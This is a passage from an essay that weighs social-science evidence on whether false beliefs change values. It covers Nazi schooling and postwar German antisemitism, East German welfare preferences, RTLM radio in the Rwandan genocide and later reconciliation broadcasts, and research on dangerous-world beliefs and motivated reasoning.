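A child born in 1925 was eight when Hitler came to power and spent nearly all of their school years under the Nazis, while a child born in 1935 had only about four years of Nazi schooling. If schooling caused the antisemitism, people born in the 1920s should be more antisemitic than those born in the 1930s. They did score higher on broad antisemitism, and the women among them were more often committed antisemites, but the men were not. Voigtländer and Voth think this is because many of the most fanatical young men died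 in the Waffen-SS, the armed branch of the SS, which took volunteers and had very high casualties. In places with more antisemitic violence before and during the war, fewer men born in the 1920s survived to enter the sample.

Voth has said of this explanation, "We can't prove it, but it seems likely to us", according to Israel365 News' *Study*. The result for women supports it well, since far fewer of them died at the front. Still, it is an explanation for a result that did not fit, and it doesn't explain why a few years of Nazi schooling should have had such a large effect on the 1930s generation, the youngest of whom had barely started school in 1945. Voigtländer and Voth point to research in which preschool children already prefer their own group, and to the memoirs of Alfons Heck, a former Hitler Youth leader, who recalled taking in nationalist teaching at five and six.

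Children born in the 1930s also lived through bombing, hunger, defeat and occupation, any of which might have left them bitter. In their working paper, Voigtländer and Voth tested whether people from heavily bombed cities were more antisemitic, since Nazi propaganda had blamed the air raids on a Jewish conspiracy. They found no such link, either in the whole sample or among those born from 1920 to 1939.

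### Whether their values changed

The main finding concerns beliefs. All three questions behind the committed measure are about what Jews supposedly do or have done, and none asks about equal rights. The 5.8 points show that many people who heard these claims as children still believed them fifty or sixty years later, but they do not show a change in values.

The broad measure averages seven answers, including those on equal rights, neighbours and marriage. The difference of 0.35 in that average could come from a difference of 0.35 on every question, or from 0.82 on each of the three claims about Jews and none on the other four. Voigtländer and Voth write that this generation is more inclined to deny Jews equal rights and to resent them as neighbours or relatives. But their regressions use only the average, so the size of the difference on those questions is unclear.

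Even a large difference on equal rights would not settle whether false beliefs had changed people's values, because someone convinced that Jews control world affairs may see restricting a group's rights as self-defence, like the voter in the housing ballot. The correction test cannot help with committed antisemites either, because by definition they still hold the beliefs.

The surveys contain enough data for a rough version of the test. An investigator could compare Germans born in the 1930s who firmly reject all three claims with younger Germans who reject them just as firmly, and see whether the older group is still more opposed to equal rights or to a Jewish neighbour. If it is, something has persisted after the belief, or at least the lessons, ended. The test would be rough because nobody knows which of the older Germans once believed the claims, and some may have had parents who told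 them at the time that their teachers were lying.

A general loss of concern for fairness should also show in answers about other groups, such as Turks or asylum seekers. In the working paper, hostility to foreigners falls even more steeply with year of birth than broad antisemitism does. The bump for the Nazi generation appeared when Voigtländer and Voth removed the part of broad antisemitism that a respondent's hostility to foreigners and right-wing politics could predict. This generation therefore stands out for its views of Jews in particular. That fits surviving false beliefs or surviving dislike better than a lower weight on fairness, although the method would also hide any part of a value change that affected attitudes to Jews and foreigners equally.

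Even if their values did change, the false claims might not have been the cause, because the schools also taught hatred directly. In *Taught to hate*, Voigtländer and Voth (2015) quote a mathematics exercise that gives Germany's population in 1933 as 66,060,000, of whom 499,682 were Jews, and asks for the percentage of "aliens". The arithmetic is ordinary, but the pupil absorbs the word "aliens". They also describe a classroom photograph in which two Jewish pupils stand in front of the class looking at the floor, while the teacher points to a handwritten warning that the Jew is "our greatest enemy".

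A child in that classroom learned a supposed fact about Jews, but also learned to despise them and that the teacher and the other children approved. The Hitler Youth, which became compulsory, taught the same ideas after school, and 45 of the 105 pages of its official handbook dealt with racial ideology. Children learned the false facts and the contempt together, so comparing people born in different years cannot separate the effects of the two.

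### Where the lessons took hold

Nazi teaching worked better in some places than in others. Between 1890 and 1912, several parties whose main purpose was to oppose Jews competed in German elections. Voigtländer and Voth matched these parties' local vote to the modern survey answers and found that the 1930s generation differs most from other generations where the parties had done well.

In places where the antisemitic parties had won no votes, people born in the 1930s were an estimated 4.3 percentage points more likely than others to be committed antisemites. Where those parties had averaged 10 per cent of the vote, the difference was about 8.3 points. Among Germans born in other decades, the same 10 per cent was associated with an increase of less than half a point, too small to distinguish from chance.

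This also strengthens the case that Nazi rule was responsible. Ageing, hunger or defeat should make people more prejudiced in every town, and there is no obvious reason they would do so mainly where antisemites had won votes forty years earlier. The working paper reports the reverse pattern for left-wing votes. Where Social Democrats and Communists had won no votes in the 1920s, the generation born from 1920 to 1939 scored about 0.57 points higher on broad antisemitism than others. In the towns where these parties were strongest, the difference was about 0.12, which is not statistically significant.

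The two economists attribute the pattern to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept claims that fit what one already thinks. That seems an odd description of six-year-olds, who had few prejudices to confirm, unlike the adults around them. A simpler explanation is that children in some towns heard the same thing from their teacher, parents and neighbours, while children in others heard a parent contradict the teacher. Heck recalled that children born into Nazism had no chance unless their parents resisted, and that few did.

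Other results in the working paper fit the explanation that people take on the norms of those around them. First-generation immigrants' views about foreigners had no reliable connection with those of the Germans in their town. Their children, who had grown up there, had views that resembled the locals', even though people from immigrant families seem especially unlikely to pick up a dislike of foreigners. The link between modern antisemitism and voting a century earlier was also strongest in the towns where immigrants' children had adapted most.

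Voigtländer and Voth also tested whether local propaganda mattered. They counted radio subscribers, cinema seats and Nazi party members per head in each town, and none of these predicted how much more antisemitic the Nazi generation was. The estimates were close to zero and fairly precise. They conclude that schools and youth organizations probably made that generation more antisemitic. But they inferred this by elimination, because nearly every child went through both, leaving no untaught group for comparison. Subscriber numbers are also a poor measure of what children heard, because a child without a radio at home could listen at school or next door.

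In towns where the 1930s generation contains many committed antisemites, people born after 1945 are also more antisemitic, as are those born after 1955, 1965 and 1975. Differences in how the towns voted before the First World War do not fully explain this. The younger people never attended Nazi schools, so if the connection is causal, they must have learned their views from parents, teachers or neighbours who had. Something more recent in those towns, such as local politics, could instead have influenced old and young alike, and answers collected in 1996 and 2006 cannot rule that out.

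### Fading after 1945

Voth told the Associated Press that the effect is striking because "it doesn't go away afterward" (The Forward, *Germans Who Grew Up in Nazi Era More Anti-Semitic*). The evidence shows only that the Nazi generation was still more antisemitic than everyone else in 1996. That generation may have lost much of its antisemitism by then, since nobody questioned the same people in both 1945 and 1996.

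Polls of the whole population suggest that opinion changed slowly at first, despite defeat and the public exposure of the Holocaust. According to surveys that Voigtländer and Voth collect, the American military government classed almost 40 per cent of Germans as antisemites in 1946, nearly half of them "hard-core". German pollsters put the figure at about a third in the early 1950s, and later studies found similar proportions into the 1970s. A West German survey in 1989 classed 14 per cent as having extreme or significantly negative views of Jews, and only 46 per cent as free of antisemitism. The pollsters used different questions and cut-offs, so these figures don't give a reliable rate of decline.

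The occupying powers tried to correct Germans' beliefs in different ways. In the American zone, officials investigated a large part of the population and made many people visit concentration camps or sit through films about them. Contemporaries recalled that the Americans could not make those who attended watch. Minor offenders often received quick punishment while important Nazis escaped it, and German support for the programme fell from 57 per cent in 1946 to 17 per cent in 1949. The British concentrated on senior officials and caused less resentment.

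In the modern surveys, 6.7 per cent of people in the former American zone were committed antisemites, compared with 3.9 per cent in the British zone, 3.0 per cent in the Soviet zone and 7.6 per cent in the French zone, where the sample covers few towns. The difference between the American and British zones remained when Voigtländer and Voth allowed for earlier voting, and when they compared only places within 100 kilometres of the border between the two. They think the fairer process in the British zone persuaded more people. That may be right, but German states run their own schools and state borders largely followed zone borders, so decades of different teaching could also explain the difference.

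### East Germans and the welfare state

The low figure for the Soviet zone reflects forty years of East German rule as well as the occupation. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006), in *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, examined another legacy of those years using an annual survey of the same households. In 1997 and 2002, interviewers asked who should be responsible for people's financial security when they are unemployed, ill, old, in need of care or supporting a family. Depending on the question, East Germans in 1997 were 14.5 to 17 percentage points more likely than similar West Germans to answer "only the state" or "mostly the state".

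The division of Germany makes this a fairly good comparison because the border followed the positions of the armies and bargaining between the Allies, and average incomes in the two halves had been almost identical before the war. But around three million people left the East before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who disliked state control may have been the keenest to go. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln reply that if migration were the only reason for the gap, individuals would not have changed their minds after reunification, and many did. This is a good argument against migration explaining the whole gap, but migration could still explain part of it.

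The gap was larger among people who had lived under Communism longer. It was 3 to 11 points among those born after 1975 and 21 to 49 points among those born in 1930 or earlier. The 49-point gap concerned security in old age, in which elderly East Germans had a personal interest. In the Nazi case, by contrast, people who had been children stood out more than people who had been adults. One possible reason is that Jews made up less than 1 per cent of the population in 1933, and many children therefore had no personal experience against which to check what they heard. East Germans, however, formed their views of state pensions over decades of living in a state that provided them.

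An East German could prefer state provision without having been misinformed. Marxist teaching at school might explain the preference, but so might being used to the system and thinking parts of it worked. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln accept that either indoctrination or habit could produce the gap between East and West Germans. They estimate that about a quarter of the gap arose because the East was poorer and received large transfers from the West. NBER's *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*, which summarizes an earlier draft, gives a third.

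No fact would show whether the state ought to support the unemployed. But a preference for state support isn't necessarily a value, since people who care equally about security may disagree about whether the state or private insurance provides it better.

The economists did look at one belief that Communist teaching encouraged, that social conditions determine what a person can achieve in life. East Germans were 11 points more likely to agree with it. When the economists compared East and West Germans who gave the same answer, the gap in support for state provision became only slightly smaller. This comparison resembles a correction test done by statistics, but it is weak evidence that the preference does not depend on the belief, because one vague question, reduced to agree or disagree, captures very little of what people think about society. The belief may also have been true. Unemployment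 in the East was about twice the western rate, and many people who lost their jobs there could reasonably blame social conditions.

By 2002, the East–West gap had narrowed by 2.3 to 6.9 points. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln estimated that if it kept narrowing at the same rate, it would close 20 to 40 years after reunification. They attributed about two thirds of the narrowing to people changing their minds and the rest to younger people replacing older ones.

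The trend did not continue. When interviewers repeated the five questions in 2017, the gap was only a little smaller than in 2002 on every question except the one about unemployment. At the pace of those fifteen years, East and West Germans would need another century to agree about support for the sick and another two centuries to agree about support for people needing care. Among the 2,327 people who answered in all three years, there was no significant further convergence after 2002, so most of the remaining change came from younger generations replacing older ones. The rate measured over the first five years was a poor guide to the next fifteen, which is a reason to doubt arguments about the far future that rely on such rates.

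Generational replacement may also change values slowly. Among Germans born in the 1990s, those with at least one parent from the former East Germany were more likely to want the state to support families and the elderly. Whether they were born in the East or the West made no detectable difference.

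## Radio in Rwanda during and after the genocide

The German surveys mostly recorded what people thought, whereas researchers in Rwanda have had to start from what people did. Economists and political scientists have used court records of who took part in the 1994 genocide to estimate how much of the killing a radio station caused. Other researchers later tested whether radio could help the survivors and the killers live together again.

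In 1991, about a tenth of Rwandans were Tutsi, and nearly all the rest were Hutu. In October 1990 the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a rebel army made up mainly of Tutsi refugees, invaded from Uganda. In April 1994 attackers shot down the Hutu president's plane, and Hutu extremists seized the government. Soldiers, militias and civilians then killed at least 500,000 Tutsi before the RPF won the war in July.

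### What the station broadcast

Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM) went on air in July 1993 and soon became the most popular station in the country. Its founders belonged to the extremist movement Hutu Power. According to *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014), RTLM's presenters accused Tutsi civilians of conspiring with the rebels, called them cockroaches, and described killing them as self-defence. *Radio Propaganda and Genocide* adds that the Rwandan media convinced many Hutu that the Tutsi were about to commit genocide against them. The rebel army existed, but the claim that Tutsi neighbours were part of it and were planning a massacre was false.

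RTLM also told its listeners, truthfully, that the new government would not punish anyone for killing Tutsi or taking their property, and that it would treat Hutu who refused to help as accomplices of the enemy. Militias and soldiers did kill thousands of Hutu who opposed the genocide. Its message of "kill or be killed" therefore contained a false warning about the Tutsi and an accurate one about the government, and a listener who took part in the genocide could have been responding to either.

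### How much of the killing RTLM caused

RTLM had one transmitter on Mount Muhe in the north-west and another in the capital, Kigali. Its founders probably chose the sites to reach as many Hutu as possible, so villages near a transmitter may have differed from distant ones in other ways too. To account for this, Yanagizawa-Drott used radio engineers' software to predict the signal in every 90-metre square of the country and worked out how much of each village could receive RTLM. He then compared villages within the same commune, a small district, adjusting for their distance from the transmitter and their own terrain. The remaining differences in reception depended largely on whether a hill happened to lie between the village and the transmitter.

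He measured participation by counting prosecutions in the gacaca, local courts that Rwanda set up to try genocide suspects. They prosecuted about 77,000 people for organized violence, mostly by militias, and about 433,000 for violence outside any armed group. Across 1,065 villages, full reception was associated with 62 to 69 per cent more prosecutions than no reception. Militia violence was also higher where people in villages up to 10 kilometres away could hear the station.

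Yanagizawa-Drott estimated from these results that RTLM caused about 10 per cent of all participation, or 51,000 of the people prosecuted. The station accounted for 29 per cent of militia violence but only 6.5 per cent of violence by other civilians, and about three quarters of its effect on the militias came through neighbouring villages. Reception of Radio Rwanda, the much less extreme state station, made no detectable difference. This suggests that RTLM's broadcasts mattered, and not just access to a radio.

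The political scientist Straus thinks in *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects* that radio had only a marginal influence. He doubts that RTLM reached much of the countryside, and he found that none of four guesses at its range matched the places where the killing began first. Most of the killing was over by early May, but the most inflammatory broadcasts on record date mainly from mid-May onwards. Straus also surveyed 210 convicted perpetrators, chosen at random in 15 prisons. About 85 per cent of those who answered the question said that radio had not led them to take part, and nobody named it as the main reason. Most had joined after an official, a local notable or a group of violent men approached them in person.

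The point about timing is weaker than it sounds, because only four of the 34 transcripts Straus analysed are dated to the month when most of the killing happened. The survey is stronger evidence, because most of the convicted killers didn't blame the radio even though they had a strong incentive to.

Yanagizawa-Drott replies that the interviews fit his results. If RTLM persuaded a few militia leaders, who then recruited others from house to house and village to village, those recruits would truthfully say that a person had brought them in. Straus found that the minority who said radio had incited them had committed more violence and were more likely to have led it, though they may have been the most extreme to begin with. Straus kept his conclusion in *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019), a later version of his study.

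Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, objects that reception is a poor measure of listening. Africans in rural areas often carried radios to the fields or listened at a neighbour's house. One Rwandan militia member spent his mornings listening to a radio on the roof of his shop, then told people what he had heard. But if people in villages with poor reception heard the message anyway, comparing them with villages with good reception would tend to understate RTLM's effect. The objection is more damaging if the measurement errors follow a pattern, for instance because families in some kinds of terrain were more likely to live in valley bottoms, where the signal is worse.

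Danning also tested whether reception helps predict which of two villages had more prosecutions. Yanagizawa-Drott's model picked the right village 64.4 per cent of the time with the radio data and 64.5 per cent without it. This counts against a large effect but not a modest one. A typical difference in reception changed prosecutions by only 12 or 13 per cent, which the many other differences between villages could easily hide. Danning accepts that most researchers who interviewed perpetrators also think radio had some effect.

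The most serious challenge comes from a newer study, *How Radio Affects Violent Conflict* (Nyseth Nzitatira, Billing and Edgerton, 2024), which used more accurate measures of radio coverage and participation and found no significant link between them. It did find that violence was more likely to start immediately in areas with coverage. The number of participants is also uncertain. According to AAU, an association of American universities, Nyseth Nzitatira has estimated that about 240,000 civilians joined killing groups, less than half the number of prosecutions. RTLM probably helped the killing start sooner in some places, but the figure of 51,000 is no longer reliable.

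### Why taking part does not reveal a change of values

Even a perfect estimate of the broadcasts' effect would measure people's conduct rather than their values. Yanagizawa-Drott explains that the broadcasts could have worked by changing what people believed about the costs and benefits of joining in, or by making them hate Tutsi enough to want to take part for its own sake. His data cannot separate the two. However, RTLM had less effect on violence by ordinary civilians where Tutsi made up more of the population, perhaps because attacking them seemed riskier, which points towards the first explanation.

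The perpetrators in Straus's survey gave many reasons for taking part, including threats from other Hutu, obedience, fear of the war, revenge, and the chance to take land or goods. The threats alone make it hard to infer their values from their participation. The voter in the housing ballot weighed harm against unfairness and risked nothing by voting no, but a Hutu farmer who refused to join a manhunt might have been killed. That danger could outweigh a strong concern for his neighbours.

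Some perpetrators told an interviewer that they had killed for cattle and roofing metal. A man who kills out of greed gives his victim's life very little weight, but the records don't show how much weight he gave it before he heard RTLM.

A correction test would find former perpetrators who now accept that their Tutsi neighbours were not plotting against them, and ask whether they still think the killing was right. Anyone who honestly answered yes could be in danger, because Rwandan law makes "genocide ideology" a crime and defines it loosely, and the government has informants in the villages.

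### A radio drama about reconciliation

Ten years after the genocide, the organization LaBenevolencija produced *New Dawn*, a radio soap opera about two Rwandan communities that fall out over land and government favours until one attacks the other. A young couple from opposite sides defy their leaders and start a peace movement. The psychologist Paluck tested the programme's effects in a field experiment, reported in *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (2009).

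Paluck matched 12 communities into six similar pairs, then randomly assigned one community in each pair to hear *New Dawn* and the other to hear a soap opera about health. She randomly selected 40 adults in each community, 480 in all. Once a month for a year, her assistants played each group four 20-minute episodes. At the end, interviewers asked each person in private how much they agreed with a series of statements. The table gives most of the statements about violence, trauma and relations between groups.

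| Statement, shortened | Paluck's category | What it mainly measures | *New Dawn* listeners, compared with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass violence grows out of small acts | Personal belief | Factual belief | No clear difference |
| Marriage between groups contributes to peace | Personal belief | Factual belief | No clear difference |
| People can recover from trauma | Personal belief | Factual belief | Agreed less |
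| If I stand by while others do evil, I am also responsible | Personal belief | Moral judgment | No clear difference |
| There is mistrust in my community | Social norm | Perceived norm | No clear difference |
| I tell my children to marry within their own group | Social norm | Own rule of conduct | Agreed less |
| We should keep quiet when we disagree | Social norm | Own rule of conduct | Agreed less |
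| I should never talk about my painful experiences | Social norm | Own rule of conduct | Agreed less |
| It is naive to trust | Social norm | Factual belief about others | Agreed less |

Paluck concludes that the drama changed listeners' perceptions of social norms but had little effect on their personal beliefs. For example, if someone had a 50 per cent chance of telling their children to marry within their group, a year of listening to *New Dawn* would have lowered it to about 40 per cent. Yet listeners were no more convinced than anyone else that marriages between groups bring peace.

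The third column complicates that conclusion. Most of the "personal beliefs" are factual claims about violence and trauma, so the lack of change in them is almost no evidence about values. Most of the "norms" are about what respondents themselves should do, and could equally be called attitudes. The statement about mistrust in the community, which describes other people most directly, showed no clear difference. The group discussions support Paluck's reading better. In them, *New Dawn* listeners said much more often that a mixed marriage sets an example to others (27 per cent of comments, against 5.7 per cent).

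The drama's effect on behaviour is clearer. In private, both groups reported about the same amount of mistrust in their communities. In front of their neighbours, 39 per cent of the health groups' comments flatly denied there was any, compared with 7 per cent of the *New Dawn* groups' comments. The drama seems to have made people more willing to say in public what they already thought.

At a farewell party, Paluck's team gave each community a stereo and recordings of the programme, and noted how people decided to share them. The health groups usually accepted the first proposal, which was to hand everything to the local authority. Observers recorded one dissenting opinion and one comment about the group's ability to cooperate across the six health groups, and seven of each across the six *New Dawn* groups. People who have learned that disagreeing is acceptable will speak up more, whatever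 they value.

The one hint that *New Dawn* changed listeners' values was that they reported more empathy for prisoners, genocide survivors, poor people and political leaders. A change in values should affect attitudes towards several groups at once, as happened here, but the difference was small (3.52 against 3.41 on a four-point scale), and Paluck had no questionnaire on values to compare it with. She also didn't test whether any of the effects lasted.

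### Government radio and trust in private

Since the genocide, the RPF government has used Radio Rwanda to promote a single national identity in place of Hutu and Tutsi. Critics say Rwandans only pretend to accept it out of fear. To test whether attitudes have really changed, Blouin and Mukand's *Erasing Ethnicity?* (2019) also used differences in radio reception caused by hills. They studied 438 people in 52 villages. Because the government usually forbids researchers to ask about ethnicity, they identified Tutsi by whether a person could claim money from a fund for genocide survivors.

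In one task, people matched statements to pictures of Hutu and Tutsi men. Someone who keeps confusing one Hutu with another, but not with a Tutsi, is probably sorting the men by ethnicity. One sentence in the paper's introduction reverses this interpretation. People in villages with reception were 10 to 13 percentage points less likely to sort the men this way, and 15.6 points more likely to choose someone from the other ethnic group as a partner for a shared task.

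The best evidence that people weren't just pretending comes from a trust game, in which players decide how much money to risk on a partner who may not return it. Some played in private and others in public. In villages without radio reception, public offers were over 25 per cent higher than private ones, as one would expect if people were trying to look good. In villages with reception, public and private offers were nearly equal, and private offers to the other ethnic group were 47 per cent higher than in villages without it. Offers within the same group didn't differ between the two sets of villages.

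If the radio had only taught people to be careful, public offers should have risen and private ones should have stayed low. Listeners may have been so wary that they didn't believe the private game was private, but their greater trust was probably genuine in many cases. Danning's point about reception and listening applies here too.

Even genuine trust would not show that listeners' values had changed. A player who has come to believe that Tutsi partners are honest will risk more money on them out of self-interest alone. A game in which the partner can return nothing would be more informative, because players would then have no reason to give money except concern for the other person or a wish to look generous. If listeners were also more generous to the Twa, Rwanda's smallest ethnic group, the case for a change in values would be stronger.

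## Belief in a dangerous world, and whether values come first

RTLM's listeners heard a specific lie about one group, but psychologists have done far more research on general beliefs about what the world is like. Someone who thinks that many strangers would attack them given the chance may want more police and stricter schools everywhere. A belief that broad could affect judgments in as many situations as a value does, so if false beliefs ever change people's values, beliefs of this kind are among the more likely to do so.

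### Two bleak views of the world

In 2001 the psychologist John Duckitt proposed that prejudice has two sources, each starting from a different view of the social world. Syropoulos, Mah and colleagues (2025) summarize this *dual-process model* in *Changes in Dangerous and Competitive Worldviews During the Coronavirus Epidemic*. Some people see the world as dangerous, believing that society is unstable and that bad people threaten good people's way of life. Wanting safety makes them more *authoritarian*, meaning they defer to authorities, keep to convention and are hostile to people who don't. Others see the world as a competitive jungle in which people will do anything to get ahead. They come to favour a society where some groups rank above others, a preference psychologists call *social dominance orientation*.

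In the housing ballot, a voter with the first view would back the plan as a way to keep the town orderly, while a voter with the second would back it to keep their own group ahead in the queue for flats. Authoritarianism and social dominance orientation are both broader than an attitude to one group. The first resembles Schwartz's conservation values and the second resembles his power value, though psychologists usually class both as attitudes to how society should be organized.

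Syropoulos and colleagues report that when Perry, Sibley and Duckitt pooled 46 studies in 2013, they found both of the links the model predicts. But the links are not universal. *The Role of Threats in the Support of System-Justifying Beliefs* counts 186 tests from eight countries in which researchers compared these two worldviews with authoritarianism, dominance, conservatism and support for the economic system. Only 112 confirmed the expected association. In Russia, people who saw the world as dangerous favoured equality more.

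Cassario and Brandt (2024), in *Testing Theories of Threat, Individual Difference, and Ideology*, list three earlier meta-analyses of threat and conservatism in general, which found correlations of .18, .07 to .14, and .28. Even at the highest figure, threat accounts for only about 8 per cent of the differences in conservatism between people.

Some of the association may come from the wording of the questions. One statement in the competitive-world scale is "It's a dog-eat-dog world where you have to be ruthless at times". This combines a description of the world with advice on how to behave, so people who agree with it are already expressing a value. A correlation between that answer and a preference for dominance is therefore partly a correlation between two measures of the same thing.

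Experiments give better evidence that a sense of danger can come first. In 2003, Duckitt and Fisher had New Zealand undergraduates read about a future of economic decline and violent crime, and they became more authoritarian. But the students may only have been saying what a country in that state would need. In the correction test's terms, the scenario could have raised H, the harm that strict measures would prevent, without lowering w, the weight they gave to fairness.

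*From chaos to conviction* reports four surveys, with 2,852 people in all, on where such views come from. People who remembered an unpredictable childhood tended to see the world as competitive, and through that view to favour dominance. But they were recalling their childhoods as adults, and someone who now sees the world as competitive may remember more chaos than there was.

### Whether conservatives see more danger

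The psychologist Jer Clifton studies *primal world beliefs*, which are beliefs about the character of the world as a whole, such as that it is beautiful or dangerous. Clifton, Baker and colleagues introduced the idea in *Primal World Beliefs* (2019). In Scientific American's *Many Differences between Liberals and Conservatives May Boil Down to One Belief*, Clifton explains that his team went through more than 80,000 tweets and 385 influential texts, including the Bible and the Bhagavad Gita, and ended up with 26 such beliefs.

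*Tired of hating?* (Clifton and Kerry, 2023) describes a preregistered study of nine samples, with 5,461 people, mostly Americans, in which a better measure of belief in a dangerous world had a negligible association with conservatism. Clifton had expected it to show a stronger link than the older scale had. Clifton and Kerry found that the older scale had emphasized dangers that worry conservatives, such as the decline of society, over dangers that worry liberals, such as injustice. In 2016, supporters of Bernie Sanders saw the world as more threatening than supporters of Donald Trump did, according to *Project debunks the idea that conservatives think the world is more dangerous* (2022), a University of Pennsylvania press release.

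The belief that the world is hierarchical explained 20 times as much of the variation in political ideology as the belief that it is dangerous did. That could still be a modest share. If belief in danger explained 0.5 per cent of the variation, for example, belief in hierarchy would explain 10 per cent.

Clifton stresses that people who hold this belief are describing how the world is, whether or not they like it. Yet the press release defines it as the idea that people, places and things all have a value and rank. It is hard to think of a record that would refute this idea the way police records can refute a claim about crime. So the general belief that best predicts people's politics is also one of the least like a factual belief, and it would be very hard to run a correction test on it.

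Clifton and Kerry's result is weaker evidence against the dual-process model than against the older idea that fear makes people conservative, because the model links danger specifically to authoritarianism. PsyPost's *Fear predicts authoritarian attitudes across cultures with conservatives most affected* describes a survey of 84,677 people in 59 countries that used a politically neutral measure of support for authoritarian government. People who reported more threats or worried more supported such government more, even after the researchers controlled for political ideology. But PsyPost's *International study fails to find consistent relationships between conservatism and threat sensitivity* reports that Brandt and his colleagues found no consistent relationship between threat and conservatism among 60,378 people in 56 countries. Frightened people may want a strong leader without wanting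 a right-wing one. Neither survey can establish whether the fear came before the political attitudes.

### Television and the mean world

From the 1970s, the communications researcher George Gerbner and his colleagues argued that television gradually shapes its audience's beliefs about the world, a process they called *cultivation*. Television shows far more violence than most viewers will ever encounter in real life, so on this theory heavy viewers should come to believe, falsely, that the world is mean and that most people can't be trusted, even though nobody set out to spread that belief.

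Morgan and Shanahan pooled 20 years of cultivation research and found an average effect of .09. A later meta-analysis of 406 samples found an average of .107. By either estimate, television viewing accounts for about 1 per cent of the differences in how people see the world.

If television changed political attitudes only by making people feel threatened, we could estimate its effect by multiplying the correlation between television and feeling threatened (.107) by the correlation between feeling threatened and political attitudes (.28, the highest of the pooled figures). The result is about .03, which would explain less than 0.1% of the variation in those attitudes.

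Even the first link may not be causal. AURA Lab's *Cultivation theory* notes that controlling for more variables can shrink or remove the correlation, and that anxious people may simply watch more television. Experiments that change what people watch, such as those on partisan channels in the next section, avoid this problem.

However, these studies compare heavy viewers with light viewers in societies where nearly everyone watches some television and hears about it from others. If television had made the whole population more fearful, the comparison would miss most of the effect. Similar comparisons would also miss most of the effect of any other falsehood that reaches everybody, including one taught in every school.

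### Values after an attack

The attacks of 11 September 2001 made the world seem more dangerous to people far from New York, and a few researchers had measured values shortly before. Verkasalo, Goodwin and Bezmenova (2006), in *Values Following a Major Terrorist Incident*, compared matched groups totalling 419 Finnish high-school pupils. Pupils questioned the day after the attacks rated security as more important than pupils questioned before the attacks did. In the next two groups, security ratings had fallen back towards their earlier level. Pupils also rated stimulation, the value of novelty and excitement, lower after the attacks. Among 222 university students, security ratings were also higher after the attacks and closer to normal in a later group.

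Each group contained different people, so a chance difference between groups could look like a change in values. The psychologists Bardi and Goodwin call this design weaker, though still somewhat valid, and point out that most research on value change uses it. If the pattern is real, it resembles a correction test for belief in danger. The pupils' alarm presumably wore off, though nobody told them that the attacks hadn't happened, and the extra importance they gave to security largely faded too. The attacks seem to have made the pupils think about security without lastingly changing how much they cared about it. Pop and David's meta-analysis required only one measurement before an event and one after, so a rise as brief as this one could contribute to their large figure for war and terrorism.

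People did not become harsher in every way. *Character strengths before and after September 11* (Peterson and Seligman, 2003) analysed online questionnaires from 4,817 people. Those who responded in the two months after the attacks scored higher on kindness, love and gratitude, among other strengths, than those who had responded earlier, and scores were still elevated after ten months. However, people who look for a questionnaire about character after a national disaster may differ from those who find it at other times, and describing oneself as kind is not the same as valuing kindness.

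In *Boosting Belligerence*, Van de Vyver and colleagues (2016) made a similar comparison in Britain. They surveyed two nationally representative samples, 2,031 people in all, one about six weeks before the London bombings of July 2005 and the other a month after. Liberals' moral views and prejudices differed between the two surveys, but a month is too soon to know whether such a difference lasts.

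Cassario and Brandt studied threats that develop more slowly. They followed 11,189 Dutch people through up to 14 surveys between 2007 and 2023, and compared 11 measures of their political views with each year's homicide, unemployment and migration rates and with the Covid-19 pandemic. They also analysed surveys of 9,040 Americans. They found minimal support for the idea that threats move people to the right, and little sign that the effect of threats depended on personality.

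However, the homicide rate was the same for every Dutch respondent in a given year, and probably few of them knew it. People can also believe that crime is rising when it is falling. The study is therefore better evidence about the effects of real danger than of false beliefs about danger.

### Choosing facts to fit values

A person who already wants order has a motive to believe that the streets are unsafe. Syropoulos and colleagues surveyed 1,600 Americans in April 2020 and again in August 2021, a period that included the pandemic, mass protests and the attack on the Capitol. Belief in a dangerous world rose by 0.15 points on a five-point scale, while belief in a competitive world stayed the same. The rise was larger among more conservative people and among Fox News viewers. Scores also rose most among people who started low, but the scale is unreliable enough to produce that pattern even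 if nobody had really changed.

So the same events increased belief in danger more in some people than in others, depending partly on their politics. Moral convictions can have a similar influence on beliefs. Take someone who thinks that executing murderers is wrong in itself but also that executions save lives by deterring murder. The easiest way for them to avoid a painful choice is to decide that executions don't deter anyone. Liu and Ditto (2013), in *What Dilemma?*, found that the more immoral people considered an act in itself, the less likely they thought it was to do any good. This was true both in invented dilemmas, such as whether to kill one person to save several, and in real ones.

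According to Pacific Standard's *Red 'Facts,' Blue 'Facts'*, the pattern was stronger among people with strong moral convictions who considered themselves well informed. The magazine suggests that the pattern could explain why some people who oppose abortion in all cases believe that rape can't lead to pregnancy. If rape couldn't lead to pregnancy, they would never have to choose between allowing an abortion and making a woman carry a rapist's child.

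These correlations could also arise because people judge an act by what they think it leads to. Barron, Becker and Huck give firmer evidence on the direction of causation in *Motivated Political Reasoning*. In a preregistered experiment with a representative sample of 1,500 Americans, they found that moral values influenced factual beliefs, and that the influence depended on people's existing political leanings. Participants did not distort their beliefs when they stood to earn money by doing so, as they should have if people simply believed whatever paid best.

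In *What is right is right*, Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto propose that such beliefs develop in three stages: an issue takes on moral significance, then people construct factual-sounding justifications for their moral view, and then others who share the view reinforce it. On this account, the voter in the housing ballot may have wanted the group kept out before hearing anything about crime. The crime claim justifies that wish, and if someone refutes it, the voter will look for another justification. Support that survives a correction may therefore be older than the false claim, so a test of corrections also needs to measure the voter's support before they hear the claim.

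### What repeated surveys can show

Researchers who want to know which came first often survey the same people several times. Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith did this in *Ideology Justifies Morality* (2019) to test moral foundations theory, which traces people's politics to instinctive concerns about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. *Mapping the connections between politics and morality* (2013) links belief in a dangerous world to concerns about loyalty, authority and purity. In *Intuitive Ethics and Political Orientations*, Smith, Alford and colleagues reason that if the theory is right, people's moral concerns should be fairly stable, and changes in them should predict changes in politics.

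Hatemi and colleagues used two panels and a nationally representative survey, and found instead that political ideology predicted people's later moral foundations, but the foundations did not predict later ideology. Penn State's *Political affiliation may help drive and shape persons morals* reports that political attitudes were also more stable than morals, and quotes Hatemi's warning that "something predicting another measure doesn't prove causation".

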